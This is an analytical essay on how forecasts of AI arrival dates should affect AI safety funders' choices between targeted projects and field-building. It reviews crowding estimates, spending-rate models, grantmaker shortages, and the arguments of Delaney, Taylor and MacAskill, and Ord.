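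The estimates vary too much to support more than a tentative conclusion. Using the lowest estimate for every ratio in the first model gives 0.12, and using the highest gives about 150. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that switching from one person's estimates to another's could reverse the result, and that assuming a different rate of diminishing returns could change it substantially.

The first ratio is also out of date. "Soon" meant by 2035, and Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2015 that almost everyone thought AI was much more likely to come later. The median forecast on Metaculus is now 2032. If AI soon and AI later are equally likely, and the other ratios stay the same, his models give 15 and 3, both in favour of AI soon. But the other ratios will have changed because so much of the field now plans for early arrival, and AI soon may no longer be the more neglected scenario. If it has received three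 times as much work as AI later, the second model gives 0.33, which favours AI later again.

### How quickly the field gets crowded

If returns are logarithmic, the growth of the field gives a rough estimate of crowding. McAleese found that the number of technical staff grew by 21% a year. If the total amount of safety work grows at that rate, the value of a unit of work falls by a factor of about 1.21 a year. That is almost exactly the rate in the worked example, and it is within the range where S and L choose different grants. His totals for 2022 and 2025 imply growth of 40% a year, and at that rate even L would narrowly prefer the targeted grant. But a field of 1,100 people that grew by 40% a year for 25 years would end up with about five million, so that rate can't last long enough to justify L choosing the targeted grant.

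Money has grown much faster than staff. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list, Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic together gave about $490 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.7 billion in 2026, though some of this money may be double-counted. A jump like this makes each further dollar worth less. But if it happens once and soon, it reduces the value of work by the same proportion at all four dates in the example, so it doesn't affect the choice between the grants. The choice depends instead on how much the field grows between an early arrival date and a late one.

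In *Timelines to what?*, Levin (2026), a grantmaker, offers another estimate. He calculates whether someone should spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree in public policy, a slow investment similar to a fellowship. He assumes the degree would make its holder 40% more effective in each later year through 2036. He begins with rough weights from Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the lab Redwood Research, for when the most important decisions about AI will be made: 15% before 2029, 25% from 2029 to 2032, 20% from 2033 to 2036 and 40% after that. With these weights, the degree is clearly worthwhile.

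Levin then adjusts for leverage by multiplying the weight on the years before 2029 by three and dividing the weight on the years after 2036 by three, because he thinks early problems are more neglected and easier to aim at. After rescaling, the weights are 44%, 24%, 19% and 13%, and the degree is no longer worthwhile, even though his timelines have not changed. He took the multipliers from a 2024 survey within Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and says they may be "totally wrong". A factor of three over about five years is roughly 25% a year, again in the range where S and L disagree.

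These estimates make it plausible that timelines divide some funders, at least for grants with a lag of several years. They are weaker evidence than their agreement suggests, because one relies on logarithmic returns and the other on a survey about something else. The worked example also uses invented payoffs, and if the field-building grant were more productive, the range of disagreement would start at a higher rate of crowding.

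### How fast to spend

A funder also has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this decision for a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder spends some of the money on research and some on influence over AI developers, and invests the rest. In the model, the more research and influence the funder has when AGI arrives, the better the chance that it goes well.

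That chance follows an S-shaped curve. At the bottom, where hardly anyone understands the problem, more work barely helps. In the middle it helps a great deal, and near the top the problem is almost solved. The model multiplies the chance of success at each date by the probability that AGI arrives then, discounts by 2% a year for other catastrophes that would make the work useless, and adds up the results. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total. This total is the same weighted sum as in the worked example, except that the funder chooses how quickly B(t) grows and the S-shaped curve replaces a fixed w(t).

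Cook assumed that the funder started with $4 billion, which grew at 20% a year at first and eventually at 8.5%. He also assumed that doubling the research budget made research accumulate only 1.23 times as fast, and that spending on influence had even steeper diminishing returns. In his model, influence also faded, with a half-life of about three years, and cost more as other groups competed for it. The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook wrote that he had spent "at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more".

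The table gives the average share of capital that the funder should spend each year from 2022 to 2030. Difficulty refers to the chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022, which was 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. Ranges appear where Cook and Corlouer report slightly different figures in different places.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
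|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 6–8% | 5–9% |

Every figure is higher than what funders were then spending, which was at most 3% a year. Shorter timelines call for faster spending, but harder safety problems can call for faster or slower spending. When safety is hard, the funder should spend fastest if AGI is near and slowest if it is far off. The reason for spending slowly is apparently that money does little at the flat bottom of the curve, so it is better to save until there is enough to reach the steep part.

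The highest rates are also the least robust. When Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at random instead of using single guesses, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year, still slightly above what funders were spending.

Their main model is little help in choosing between targeted projects and field-building, because its research category includes both technical knowledge and trained researchers. An alternative model in their appendix is more relevant. In that model, the community has a stock of skills, people and trust that grows by itself, and it can use up some of that stock on direct work that soon goes out of date. With a median arrival date of 2040 or 2050, the community should use up at most about 3% of the stock a year. With a median of 2030, only eight years away, it should use up 5–10% a year, which still leaves at least 90% to grow.

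This apparently strong support for field-building depends on two generous assumptions: the stock grows by 40% a year at first, and new capacity can be used immediately, without the lag that makes field-building risky on short timelines. Cook and Corlouer also gave AGI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years, and note that a more substantial chance would mean more direct work at the start.

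In a follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) calculated how much a funder gains from changing her mind about timelines. He compared median arrival dates of 2027 and 2039. If a funder who was nearly certain of the later date became convinced of the earlier one and adjusted her spending, she would improve her chance of success by about 40% in relative terms. The opposite change would improve it by about 20%. If safety is hard, though, the worst mistake is to be wrongly confident in short timelines, because the funder has no money left when it is needed.

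A funder whose confidence in one of the two timelines changed by less than ten percentage points gained almost nothing by revising her plans. By this measure, a funder has little reason to rewrite her strategy each time a forecaster moves a median estimate by a year.

### What has changed since 2022

Much of the starting capital in Cook and Corlouer's model no longer exists. They estimated the money available for AI safety as 15% of a $32 billion total, rounded down, and more than half of that total was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt within a month of publication. The model discounted for catastrophes that would make safety work useless, but not for the chance that the savings themselves would disappear.

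Their criticism of slow spending is also out of date. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that the organisation is on track to commit more than $1 billion this year to technical AI safety, security and field-building, which is a quarter of the capital held by the model's single funder. Because the available capital has also grown, this doesn't show that funders now spend at the best rate, but the 2022 comparison doesn't show that they now spend too slowly either.

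The "medium" timeline in Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model had a median of 2040, which matched the Metaculus forecast at the time. The shortest timeline in their main table put the median date eight years away, but Metaculus users now expect to wait about six. A funder who reran the model with today's forecasts would therefore use a shorter timeline than any in that table, which would favor faster spending.

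Cook and Corlouer also treated safety research as independent of AI capabilities and didn't expect this to matter much. But AI now helps with research, and in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), Kokotajlo estimated that it makes work about 2 times faster. His evidence ranged from a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times in a METR study to about 4 times in a survey of Anthropic's staff. If the speedup keeps growing, a dollar spent later will buy more research than a dollar spent now, which is a reason to save some money even on short timelines. A growing speedup is also a reason to doubt any model that assigns a fixed value to an hour of a trained researcher's time.

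### Should donors ignore timing altogether?

A donor might object that large funders have already accounted for timing. If a dollar did more good in 2026 than in 2029, or the reverse, they would shift spending toward the better year until the two were equally good. A smaller donor would then gain nothing by choosing one year over the other, and saying that money is worth more now would imply that the largest funders have planned badly.

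The objection has some force against a small donor who thinks she alone has noticed a good year to give. But it concerns the year when funders spend money, whereas the formula concerns the year when AI arrives. Funders can move spending from 2029 to 2026, but if AI arrives in 2027, they can't go back and do more work before it. To equalise returns, they need probabilities for the arrival date. S and L would each equalise returns using their own probabilities and end up with different budgets.

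To move a grant to another year, funders would have to move the time and staff it requires as well as the money. Coefficient Giving says organisations need time to expand, hire and plan, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years. It also says its own staff time is the main limit on its impact. Luke Muehlhauser, who leads one of its teams, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

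In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate AI safety grants full time. During his two and a half years at Coefficient Giving, he regularly saw proposals that were probably good enough get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. A funder can't use grantmaking hours from 2029 to assess proposals in 2026.

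The worked example shows how much such a delay reduces the value of each grant. Suppose that both grants wait a year for approval, that crowding is 1.2 a year and that the targeted project needs eighteen months, like the inspection procedure. The targeted project now takes two and a half years, which is too late if AI arrives in two, and its value to S falls from 1.69 to 0.65. The field-building grant would have missed that date even without the delay, so its value falls only from 1.18 to 0.92. S now prefers field-building, so targeted projects may lose their main advantage for a slow funder with short timelines.

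Some commenters on Muehlhauser's post doubted that staff were the constraint. One, a former temporary grantmaker for SFF, named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that SFF allocates millions after part-timers investigate for a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that such organisations may want other funders, may already have a new grant, may have uses for the money that fall below Coefficient Giving's bar, or may still be waiting for an investigation. He also expected most of the new staff on his team to spend their time developing strategy and finding founders, which takes much longer than assessing applications. Another commenter asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less thoroughly.

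It has since shortened its investigations, so grantmaking capacity is more flexible than it would be under a strict version of the reply. The same staff can make more grants if a funder accepts more mistakes, but only up to a point, and this doesn't help grantees hire faster.

Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* points out that many future donors can't move their money freely either, because they hold shares in AI companies that they can't yet sell. If a donor invests in AI now and waits for a tenfold gain, those donors' shares will have risen tenfold too, so she will be richer but account for less of all giving. Manifund helps donors make early grants, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The argument also assumes that a donor's impact depends on her share of total giving, and it would fail if AI later made it possible to buy large amounts of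 good research. But it explains why a grant might achieve more now than later, even if every funder planned well.

Early money can also change when an organisation starts. In *When you donate can matter more than where*, Jesse Hoogland, founder of the research group Timaeus, recalls that the group's first research funding let it start months sooner. For a funder who expects AI within three years, those months are a noticeable fraction of the time left.

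The shortage of grantmakers and of organisations ready to grow strengthens the case for spending sooner, but not necessarily on targeted projects. *What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that no philanthropic field so young, with so little capacity to absorb money, has ever handled an influx as large as the one AI safety can expect when Anthropic and OpenAI go public. A grant that trains grantmakers or helps a founder build an organisation would make later money more useful. Such a grant builds the field, but if it does so within about a year, S has as much reason as L to fund it.

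## Why short timelines are thought to favour targeted projects

Crowding is only one of the reasons people give for planning around an early arrival of AI. In 2026, Oscar Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, listed four. With one more step, they become an argument for targeted grants:

1. If AI comes early, few people will have had the chance to work on its safety, so each of them counts for more.
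2. The near future is easier to predict, so people can aim their work at the companies, technology and governments that will matter.
3. If the overall risk of catastrophe is low, most of it lies in scenarios where AI comes unusually early.
4. Someone who prepares for early arrival can switch to longer-term work if AI turns out to be slow, but the opposite switch may come too late.
5. Targeted projects produce results soon, and field-building doesn't.

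Delaney's list doesn't include the fifth premise. He was asking which arrival dates people should plan for, and he also gave five reasons to plan for later dates. He thinks the case for early dates is slightly stronger, and suggests acting as though AI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of one's timelines.

How much this changes a funder's plans depends on the shape of her distribution. Scott Alexander's 30th percentile is about 2028, while Ord's is around 2033. By 2033, the doctoral fellowships in the opening example would have been producing papers for three years, so a funder with timelines like Ord's could follow Delaney's rule and still pay for the fellowships.

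### Who else will be working on the problem

The first premise is Cotton-Barratt's 2015 argument. Delaney adds that few people take seriously the prospect that AI will soon start improving itself very quickly, so those who do can have an outsized effect on what happens.

But the value of extra work may not keep falling the later AI arrives. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, a discussion Kokotajlo started in 2020, one contributor suggested that very late scenarios are neglected too. If AI takes that long, there has probably been an "AI winter", a period when progress stalls and interest fades, and the public may have dismissed safety researchers as doomsayers. This resembles the case in the worked example where crowding stops after ten years and even Funder S prefers field-building as a result.

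It is also unclear which scenarios are neglected today. Ord thinks that people already working on AI safety hedge strongly against early arrival. A commenter on his essay for Forethought disagreed, at least about problems other than alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), having seen almost no research on how to solve them on short timelines. If that is right, early scenarios could be crowded in alignment research but neglected in nearly every other area.

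### How well anyone can aim

If AI arrives by 2028, one of today's leading companies will probably build it, using methods similar to today's, under governments that are mostly already in office. Delaney argues that this makes it easier to choose useful work. If AI instead arrives after a long stall and relies on a technology nobody has invented yet, it's much harder to know what to do now. The inspection procedure in the opening example might be useless in 2040 if the companies it was written for no longer lead the field.

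A policy group could know exactly which officials will matter in 2027 and still be unable to influence them. One of Delaney's reasons to plan for later dates is that the Trump administration may be unusually unlikely to listen to advocates of AI safety regulation. Safety researchers, however, already have influence through their work at or with the leading AI companies, and Forethought expects them to lose much of it if governments or Chinese companies take the lead.

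Unpredictability also counts against some grants much more than others. A contributor to the 2020 discussion argued that people should acquire more general resources the further ahead they look, especially knowledge and understanding of the world, because they can't tell which specific preparations they will need. Doctoral fellowships are one such resource. Premise 2 is therefore a good reason not to fund narrow projects for 2040, but a much weaker reason not to fund researchers who could work on whatever the problem turns out to be.

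### Where the risk lies

The third premise applies only to people who think AI will probably go well. They are likely to see most of the danger in scenarios that leave little time to prepare. Delaney suggests that half of all the risk might then lie in the earliest fifth of the distribution. This requires AI that arrives in that fifth to be four times as dangerous as AI that arrives later. If the chance of catastrophe is 20% in the first case and 5% in the second, each contributes 4 percentage points to an overall risk of 8%.

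This can't work for someone who thinks the overall risk is high. If the overall risk is 40%, catastrophe would have to be certain in the earliest fifth, and above 40% its probability there would have to exceed 100%.

There is little evidence on how steeply the danger falls if AGI arrives later. Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) gives a 50% risk if AGI arrives between 2025 and 2029, 28% if it arrives in the 2030s and about 15% after that, though these figures may be one user's rather than the site's combined forecast. By these figures, early arrival is roughly two to three times as dangerous as later arrival, which is a smaller difference than Delaney's example requires.

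Delaney offers pessimists the opposite argument, which he calls "playing to your outs", after the card-game term for the few cards that could still save a losing hand. He argues that if AI will almost certainly go badly when it comes early, it is better to work on scenarios where it comes late, because there is still a chance in those.

An S-shaped curve like the one in Cook and Corlouer's model can support both arguments. If the curve is logistic, a small amount of extra work raises the chance of success, p, in proportion to p × (1 − p). The optimist above puts p at 80% if AI comes early and 95% if it comes late, so extra work does about 3.4 times as much good in the early case (0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, compared with 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). For a pessimist who puts p at 2% if AI comes early and 50% if it comes late, the products are 0.0196 and 0.25, so extra work does about thirteen times as much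 good in the late case.

The optimist and the pessimist disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe, but they could have identical timelines. A funder who switched camps would have reason to change her grants even if her timeline forecast stayed the same.

### Switching plans later

Delaney argues that people can respond more easily to new evidence about the pace of AI if they start by preparing for its early arrival. Suppose a funder gives the same amount every year and thinks AI is equally likely to arrive in 2031 or 2041. If she spends everything until 2031 on the early scenario and AI doesn't arrive, she still has ten years of giving for the late one. If she starts with the late scenario and AI arrives in 2031, it is too late to fund preparation for the early one.

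This assumes that work on the late scenario can be postponed without loss. Delaney makes an exception for community-building, which takes years of consecutive effort and "cannot be speedrun at the end". He also thinks some international agreements may need a long series of steps.

In the worked example, suppose a funder plans to make both grants but has to make one of them three years late. If she delays the targeted grant, she loses its 5 units of work if AI arrives in two years and nothing if it arrives at one of the later dates. If she delays the field-building grant, she loses three years of output, or 6 units, at every arrival date except the earliest. The table shows the expected loss with crowding of 1.2 a year.

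| Grant made three years late | Expected loss for S | Expected loss for L |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Field-building | 0.78 | 0.60 |

S should make the targeted grant first, and L should start with field-building. Without crowding, both should start with field-building. The option-value argument therefore doesn't give every funder a reason to start with targeted work. It favours whichever grant would lose more value if delayed, which depends on timelines and crowding, as the original choice did.

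Researchers can also change course more easily than the funder can. Those who finish the inspection procedure in 2028 can move to another problem if AI is still far away, and Forethought likewise expects that work aimed at short timelines would build a research community that could be useful later. But the funder can't get her $5 million back, so she can redirect only the money she hasn't spent.

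### What the future is worth if nobody loses control

In a January 2026 note for Forethought, Mia Taylor and the philosopher Will MacAskill go beyond preventing catastrophe and ask how good the future would be if people did prevent an AI takeover. If that also varies with the arrival date, preventing a takeover is worth more in some scenarios than in others.

Taylor and MacAskill compare three dates by which AI could fully automate AI research and development:

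- By the end of 2027, a leading American company would almost certainly be first. The world would look much as it does now, with no binding international agreements on transformative AI, and AI would probably improve very rapidly afterwards.
- By 2035, the United States would probably still lead, but China might have overtaken it. Governments and businesses would have had a decade to get used to AI.
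- By 2045, the two countries would be about equally likely to lead, and the improvement afterwards would probably be slower.

A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, gives the formula for the impact someone can have if AI arrives at a given date:

ΔEV = (Pₓ − P_b) × K_b + Pₓ × (Kₓ − K_b)

P is the probability of avoiding a takeover. K is the value of a future without one, on a scale where 0 is a future after a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The subscript b stands for what happens by default, and x for what happens if someone makes the best use of their resources. The first part of the formula is the value of making a takeover less likely, and the second is the value of improving a future without one.

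Suppose P is 80% and K is 0.20 by default. Raising P to 81% is worth 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002. Raising K to 0.21 instead is worth 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, four times as much.

To estimate K, Taylor and MacAskill assume that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible one, and that reaching such a future requires meeting four conditions. No group of fewer than twenty people can end up controlling nearly everything. There must be no other global catastrophe, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic. Enough people with sufficiently good values must hold some power. Those people must also avoid locking in their values too early, avoid adopting harmful ideas, and strike bargains with people who want something else. Each probability below assumes that there is no takeover and that the earlier conditions have been met.

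| Hurdle | Taylor: 2027 | Taylor: 2035 | Taylor: 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | MacAskill: 2035 | MacAskill: 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
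| **Value of the future (K)** | **0.21** | **0.27** | **0.14** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.043** |

For 2027, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every other country, and a 22% chance of a coup if it does. She gives China a 10% chance of gaining that advantage, and a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if it does. Together, these estimates imply a risk of about 24%. By 2045, she expects the risk of an American coup to fall to 7% but China's chance of gaining the advantage to rise to 50%. Both authors think the middle date is best because institutions would have had some time to prepare and China would be less likely to be in charge than in 2045.

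In the bottom row, Taylor's value for 2035 is 1.29 times her value for 2027, and MacAskill's is 1.54 times his. Someone who could lower the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. This comparison leaves out how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks 2027 is half as likely as 2035 would need to lower the risk by about 2.6 to 3.1 points in the 2027 scenario.

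### How far to trust the numbers

Taylor and MacAskill call their work a rough research note and say that some of its simplifying assumptions are too strong. They expected the latest date to rank highest until they considered how much influence China might have by then. They warn that they could easily have ranked 2027 first with a slightly different model, or by repeating the exercise on another day. They want readers to include the value of the future in the calculation, rather than adopt any particular estimate of it.

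The threshold also depends mostly on the hurdles Taylor and MacAskill were least sure about. Taylor calls her numbers for values and reflection "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. If only the first two hurdles counted, 2035 would be 4% better than 2027 on Taylor's numbers and 6% better on MacAskill's. A funder who wants to avoid dictatorship and mass death but has no view about which values should prevail can therefore almost ignore the threshold. MacAskill's figures for good enough values are low partly because he gives some weight to a narrow standard that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet. Many funders would reject that standard.

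Taylor's arithmetic also seems to contain a slip. Her four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16 rather than 0.14. This reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% on her numbers, but doesn't affect the comparison with 2027.

### Why money and labour point to different dates

Forethought doesn't quantify how much anyone could reduce the risk of takeover at each date, but it gives reasons why the amount could be larger or smaller if takeover comes later. More time lets resources compound, and Forethought cites past growth of 10–25% a year in effective altruism, the movement from which much of the AI safety field came. But governments and other institutions will also have had more time to act, so there will probably be less risk left and more people working to reduce it.

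The note concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately should aim at short timelines, because they may well clear the threshold, but that funders should aim nearer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well when there is no time to start organisations or train staff. With more time, funders can increase spending gradually. If AI improves more slowly after it automates research, they may also have a long period in which they can pay for AI systems to do safety research, running as many copies as they can afford without having to recruit people.

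Crowding makes this conclusion harder to reach than the threshold suggests. If the value of a unit of safety work falls by a factor of 1.2 a year, it is worth about 4.3 times as much in 2027 as in 2035. The better future in the 2035 scenario offsets only a factor of 1.3 to 1.5. A funder should therefore aim at 2035 only if each dollar buys less than about a third as much useful work in the 2027 scenario as in the 2035 scenario, again leaving aside how likely each scenario is.

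Whether that is true depends on the size of the budget. It's plausible for someone trying to spend $20 billion before the end of 2027 in a field with little more than a thousand people and a few dozen grantmakers. It's much less plausible for a donor with $100,000 and a request from a team that has already hired its researchers and is running out of computing budget, because her money could be useful within weeks. The note's distinction is really between grants that put existing people to work and grants that need people the field doesn't have yet. A funder can make both kinds, and the argument for labour applies to the first.

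A funder aiming at 2035 also doesn't necessarily need to pay for doctorates now. Forethought mentions training researchers and launching organisations among the things that more time makes possible, but a funder could instead invest the money and pay for AI systems to do research in the 2030s. Money that grows at 10% a year roughly doubles by 2035. Saving may then be better than funding fellowships, unless it is people trained today who will know what to ask the AI systems to do.

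The timelines to target change again for funders who want to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing AI-assisted coups or helping the public reason well. Their work matters only if people avoid an AI takeover, which Forethought thinks is more likely if AI comes late. Forethought tentatively recommends aiming this work at timelines of more than ten years, such as AI arriving in 2045, although it isn't sure whether people would be more or less able to improve the future by then.

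### Replies on the forums

In a comment on Ord's essay for Forethought, Ryan Greenblatt takes the opposing view and thinks that most people should focus on short timelines. Besides neglect and predictability, he argues that people generally have more leverage when the risk is higher, and that they think more clearly about problems that are close and concrete. He put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research at perhaps 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. He also expects work aimed at short timelines to stay more useful if AI comes later than work aimed at long timelines would if AI comes sooner.

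In a footnote, Greenblatt narrowed "most people" to most of the available labour, weighted by its quality. He could therefore agree with Taylor and MacAskill that funders should target longer timelines. He was most sympathetic to the counterargument that much of the field's work should go into improving the future beyond avoiding takeover, and that such work has more leverage on long timelines. He doubted both claims but was very uncertain.

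Another commenter challenged his claim that work for short timelines does little harm if AI turns out to be slow. The commenter wrote that AI companies such as Anthropic use the same reasoning to justify building the most advanced systems themselves, which speeds up the race. This is a fair warning about some uses of the argument, but a grant for an inspection procedure hardly carries the same risk. A reader of Taylor and MacAskill's note, in contrast to Greenblatt, worried that the field gives medium and long timelines too little attention, perhaps because of social pressures.

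### Fast grants and narrow grants

One of Delaney's readers wanted something more practical, a grid with kinds of work down the side, AI arrival dates across the top and a rough estimate of leverage in each cell. Nobody has filled one in, but Delaney and Forethought together say which dates suit several kinds of work. The third column below applies the definition of field-building given at the start.

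| Kind of work | Dates it suits | Enlarges the field? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy work inside AI companies | Very early | No | Delaney |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Early | No | Forethought |
| US government policy | Nearly all | No | Delaney |
| Policy in China and in middle powers | Medium and late | No | Delaney |
| Support for candidates for junior political office | 2035 or 2045 | No | Forethought |
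| Outreach to school and university students | 2035 or 2045 | Yes | Forethought |
| A safety research community in China | Late | Yes | Forethought |

The table gives some support to premise 5, since all the work that suits only early dates is targeted. But two of the four kinds of work that suit later dates don't enlarge the field, and short timelines weaken the case for them as much as for field-building.

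The table also lists no quick way to enlarge the field. Delaney says that growing the AI safety community suits medium and long timelines, but does not distinguish doctorates from programmes as short as MATS.

Premises 1, 3 and 4 are about when work has to be finished, and they support any grant that meets the deadline. Only premise 2 is about subject matter. If a funder knows which company and which technology will matter, she has less need for researchers who can work on any problem, and a narrow project may be the better grant. This reason to prefer narrow grants on short timelines doesn't depend on how quickly they produce results.

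The shortage of people is a reason to favour field-building even on short timelines. Forethought expects talent, rather than money, to be the main constraint if AI comes early. A course that moves twenty experienced engineers into safety work by next summer would ease that constraint, while another targeted project would have to compete for the same few people. For a funder with short timelines, the choice between the course and the project depends less on when AI arrives than on whether the project already has a team.

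## Why long timelines are thought to favour broad field-building

The case for slow field-building, such as doctorates, research centres and whole new disciplines, depends on long timelines, whereas a three-month course can be useful even on short ones. Proponents of slow field-building argue that trained researchers train others, so the workforce compounds, and that some work takes years however much money a funder has. They also expect AI that arrives late to come from different companies and different methods, under different governments, which would make general skill more useful than a project fitted to today's systems. They assume, usually without arguing for it, that people with general training will work on catastrophic risk when it matters.

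### Growth that compounds

In *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, Toby Ord draws his examples of compounding from his own career. As a graduate student, he decided to give away much of his lifetime income. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can to help other people do the same. More than 10,000 people have since joined, and he reckons this has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. He also remembers meeting Allan Dafoe ten years earlier, when Dafoe was trying to found a field called "AI governance" and Ord didn't understand what Dafoe meant. Hundreds of people now work in that field.

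Ord chose these successes with hindsight. Many organisations never grow past their first fifty members, and Ord leaves them out, so a funder can't tell from his cases how often a new grant will lead to similar growth.

The table shows how the worked example changes if the field-building grant's recruits train others, so that the grant's yearly output grows. In the original example, the grant produced nothing for three years and then a steady 2 units of work a year. The table keeps the three-year lag and the crowding of 1.2 a year, and the targeted grant is still worth 1.69 to Funder S, who has fairly short timelines, and 0.67 to Funder L, who has long ones.

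| Yearly growth in the grant's output | Field-building, value to S | Field-building, value to L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.18 | 1.29 |
| 10% | 1.65 | 2.15 |
| 20% | 2.75 | 4.50 |

L prefers field-building in every row. S is nearly indifferent at 10% but clearly prefers field-building at 20%, which is close to the rate at which the technical workforce has been growing. Fast enough compounding is therefore a reason to favour field-building even on fairly short timelines.

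The growth also has to last. If output grows by 20% a year but levels off after the fourth year of output, field-building is worth 1.63 to S and she goes back to the targeted grant. Growth could easily stall that soon, because the people a grant trains may find no senior researcher to employ them, or may take jobs that involve no teaching. If growth stalled across the whole field, however, crowding would stop as well, and each further unit of work would keep more of its value.

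### Work that takes years at any budget

Ord's clearest example of serial work is writing a book. An author has to plan it, win a contract, write it and wait for the publisher to release it. It then takes another year or more to have much effect. He puts the total at about five years, and a larger grant would barely shorten it. He nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on threats to humanity's survival, because he thought AGI might be too close. He now meets many people working on those threats who tell him the book inspired them.

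Agreements between rival governments can take longer still, because some steps may have to wait until politicians are willing to consider them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that the superpowers couldn't have begun by sawing up their bombers. American officials first had to accept destroying planes they had already built, which was easier once they realised that the other side would lose just as many. He thinks the United States and China could do something similar with AI chips.

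AI may speed up the reading, writing and calculation in such work. But Ord points out that some experience takes calendar time even for AI systems, because running more copies can't provide experience of events that haven't happened yet.

The need to do some work in sequence is a reason to favour field-building only where training people is the slow step. This is true of a doctorate and of founding a discipline, where the first generation has to settle on its questions before it can teach the next.

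### A different world in 2035

Like Delaney, Ord finds an early arrival easier to picture than a late one, and he describes how different the world might be by 2035. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models, and nobody had published the transformer, the design behind them. Another nine years could change the technology just as much. By then, a bubble might have burst and eliminated today's leading companies. American export controls might have backfired by giving China thirteen years to build its own chip industry, or China might have invaded Taiwan and cut off the West's main source of chips. Unemployment might have reached double digits and changed what voters want done about AI.

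Ord concludes that people who take late arrival seriously should be more open to plans that wouldn't work today and less excited about plans tailored to current conditions. They should also be slower to compromise their values to please whoever now runs the companies and governments. For example, he says in the interview that there is no point in trying to build a European alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but that this could be the most important thing to do if it is ten years away.

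Researchers can adapt to such changes more easily than a project like the inspection procedure can, but their training also goes out of date. A student who learned to build language systems in 2017 would have had to relearn much of the craft within a few years, though her knowledge of statistics and her sense of what makes a good experiment would have lasted. Fellowships that teach lasting skills suit long timelines best, but their graduates will probably be less useful in their first year than people trained on current models.

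Ord mentions that by 2035, people may dismiss the idea of AI risk because so many years have passed without the upheaval safety researchers talked about. This is a danger to field-building itself, since people trained to work on AI safety won't necessarily stay in the field once it has fallen out of favour.

### Why expert disagreement calls for a wide distribution

Funders can take these arguments seriously without expecting long timelines. Ord's central claim is that nearly everyone should have broad timelines, with substantial probability on both early and late dates, because well-informed people have seen the same evidence and still disagree.

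In early 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly come by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Anyone who adopts one of these views and ignores the other must think it very unlikely that the other person is the better judge. Ord finds this unreasonable between equals, since each will be the better judge about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no one person is well placed to judge.

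One remedy is to average the forecasts. If one forecaster gives an 80% chance of AI within five years and another gives 10%, someone who trusts them equally should put the chance at 45%. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to mix the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil in this way.

Most forecasters' distributions are also wide. Epoch AI collected leading estimates in 2023, and every one had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. Surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023 produced combined intervals from years to centuries. The researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between the two surveys.

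Averaging makes sense only if the forecasters deserve roughly equal trust. Much of Ord's evidence is from 2023. Since then, superforecasters, who tend to give late dates, have underestimated AI progress the most. A funder who therefore trusts them less will get an earlier distribution than Ord's, though probably still a wide one.

Readers with shorter timelines also resisted the averaging. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on Forethought's essay on the forum LessWrong, wrote that deferring to other experts doesn't move his dates much, though it makes his distribution a bit wider and its median later. He usually states probabilities close to what he believed before deferring, to avoid "deference cascades", in which people count the same opinion several times because everyone reports a view already adjusted towards everyone else's.

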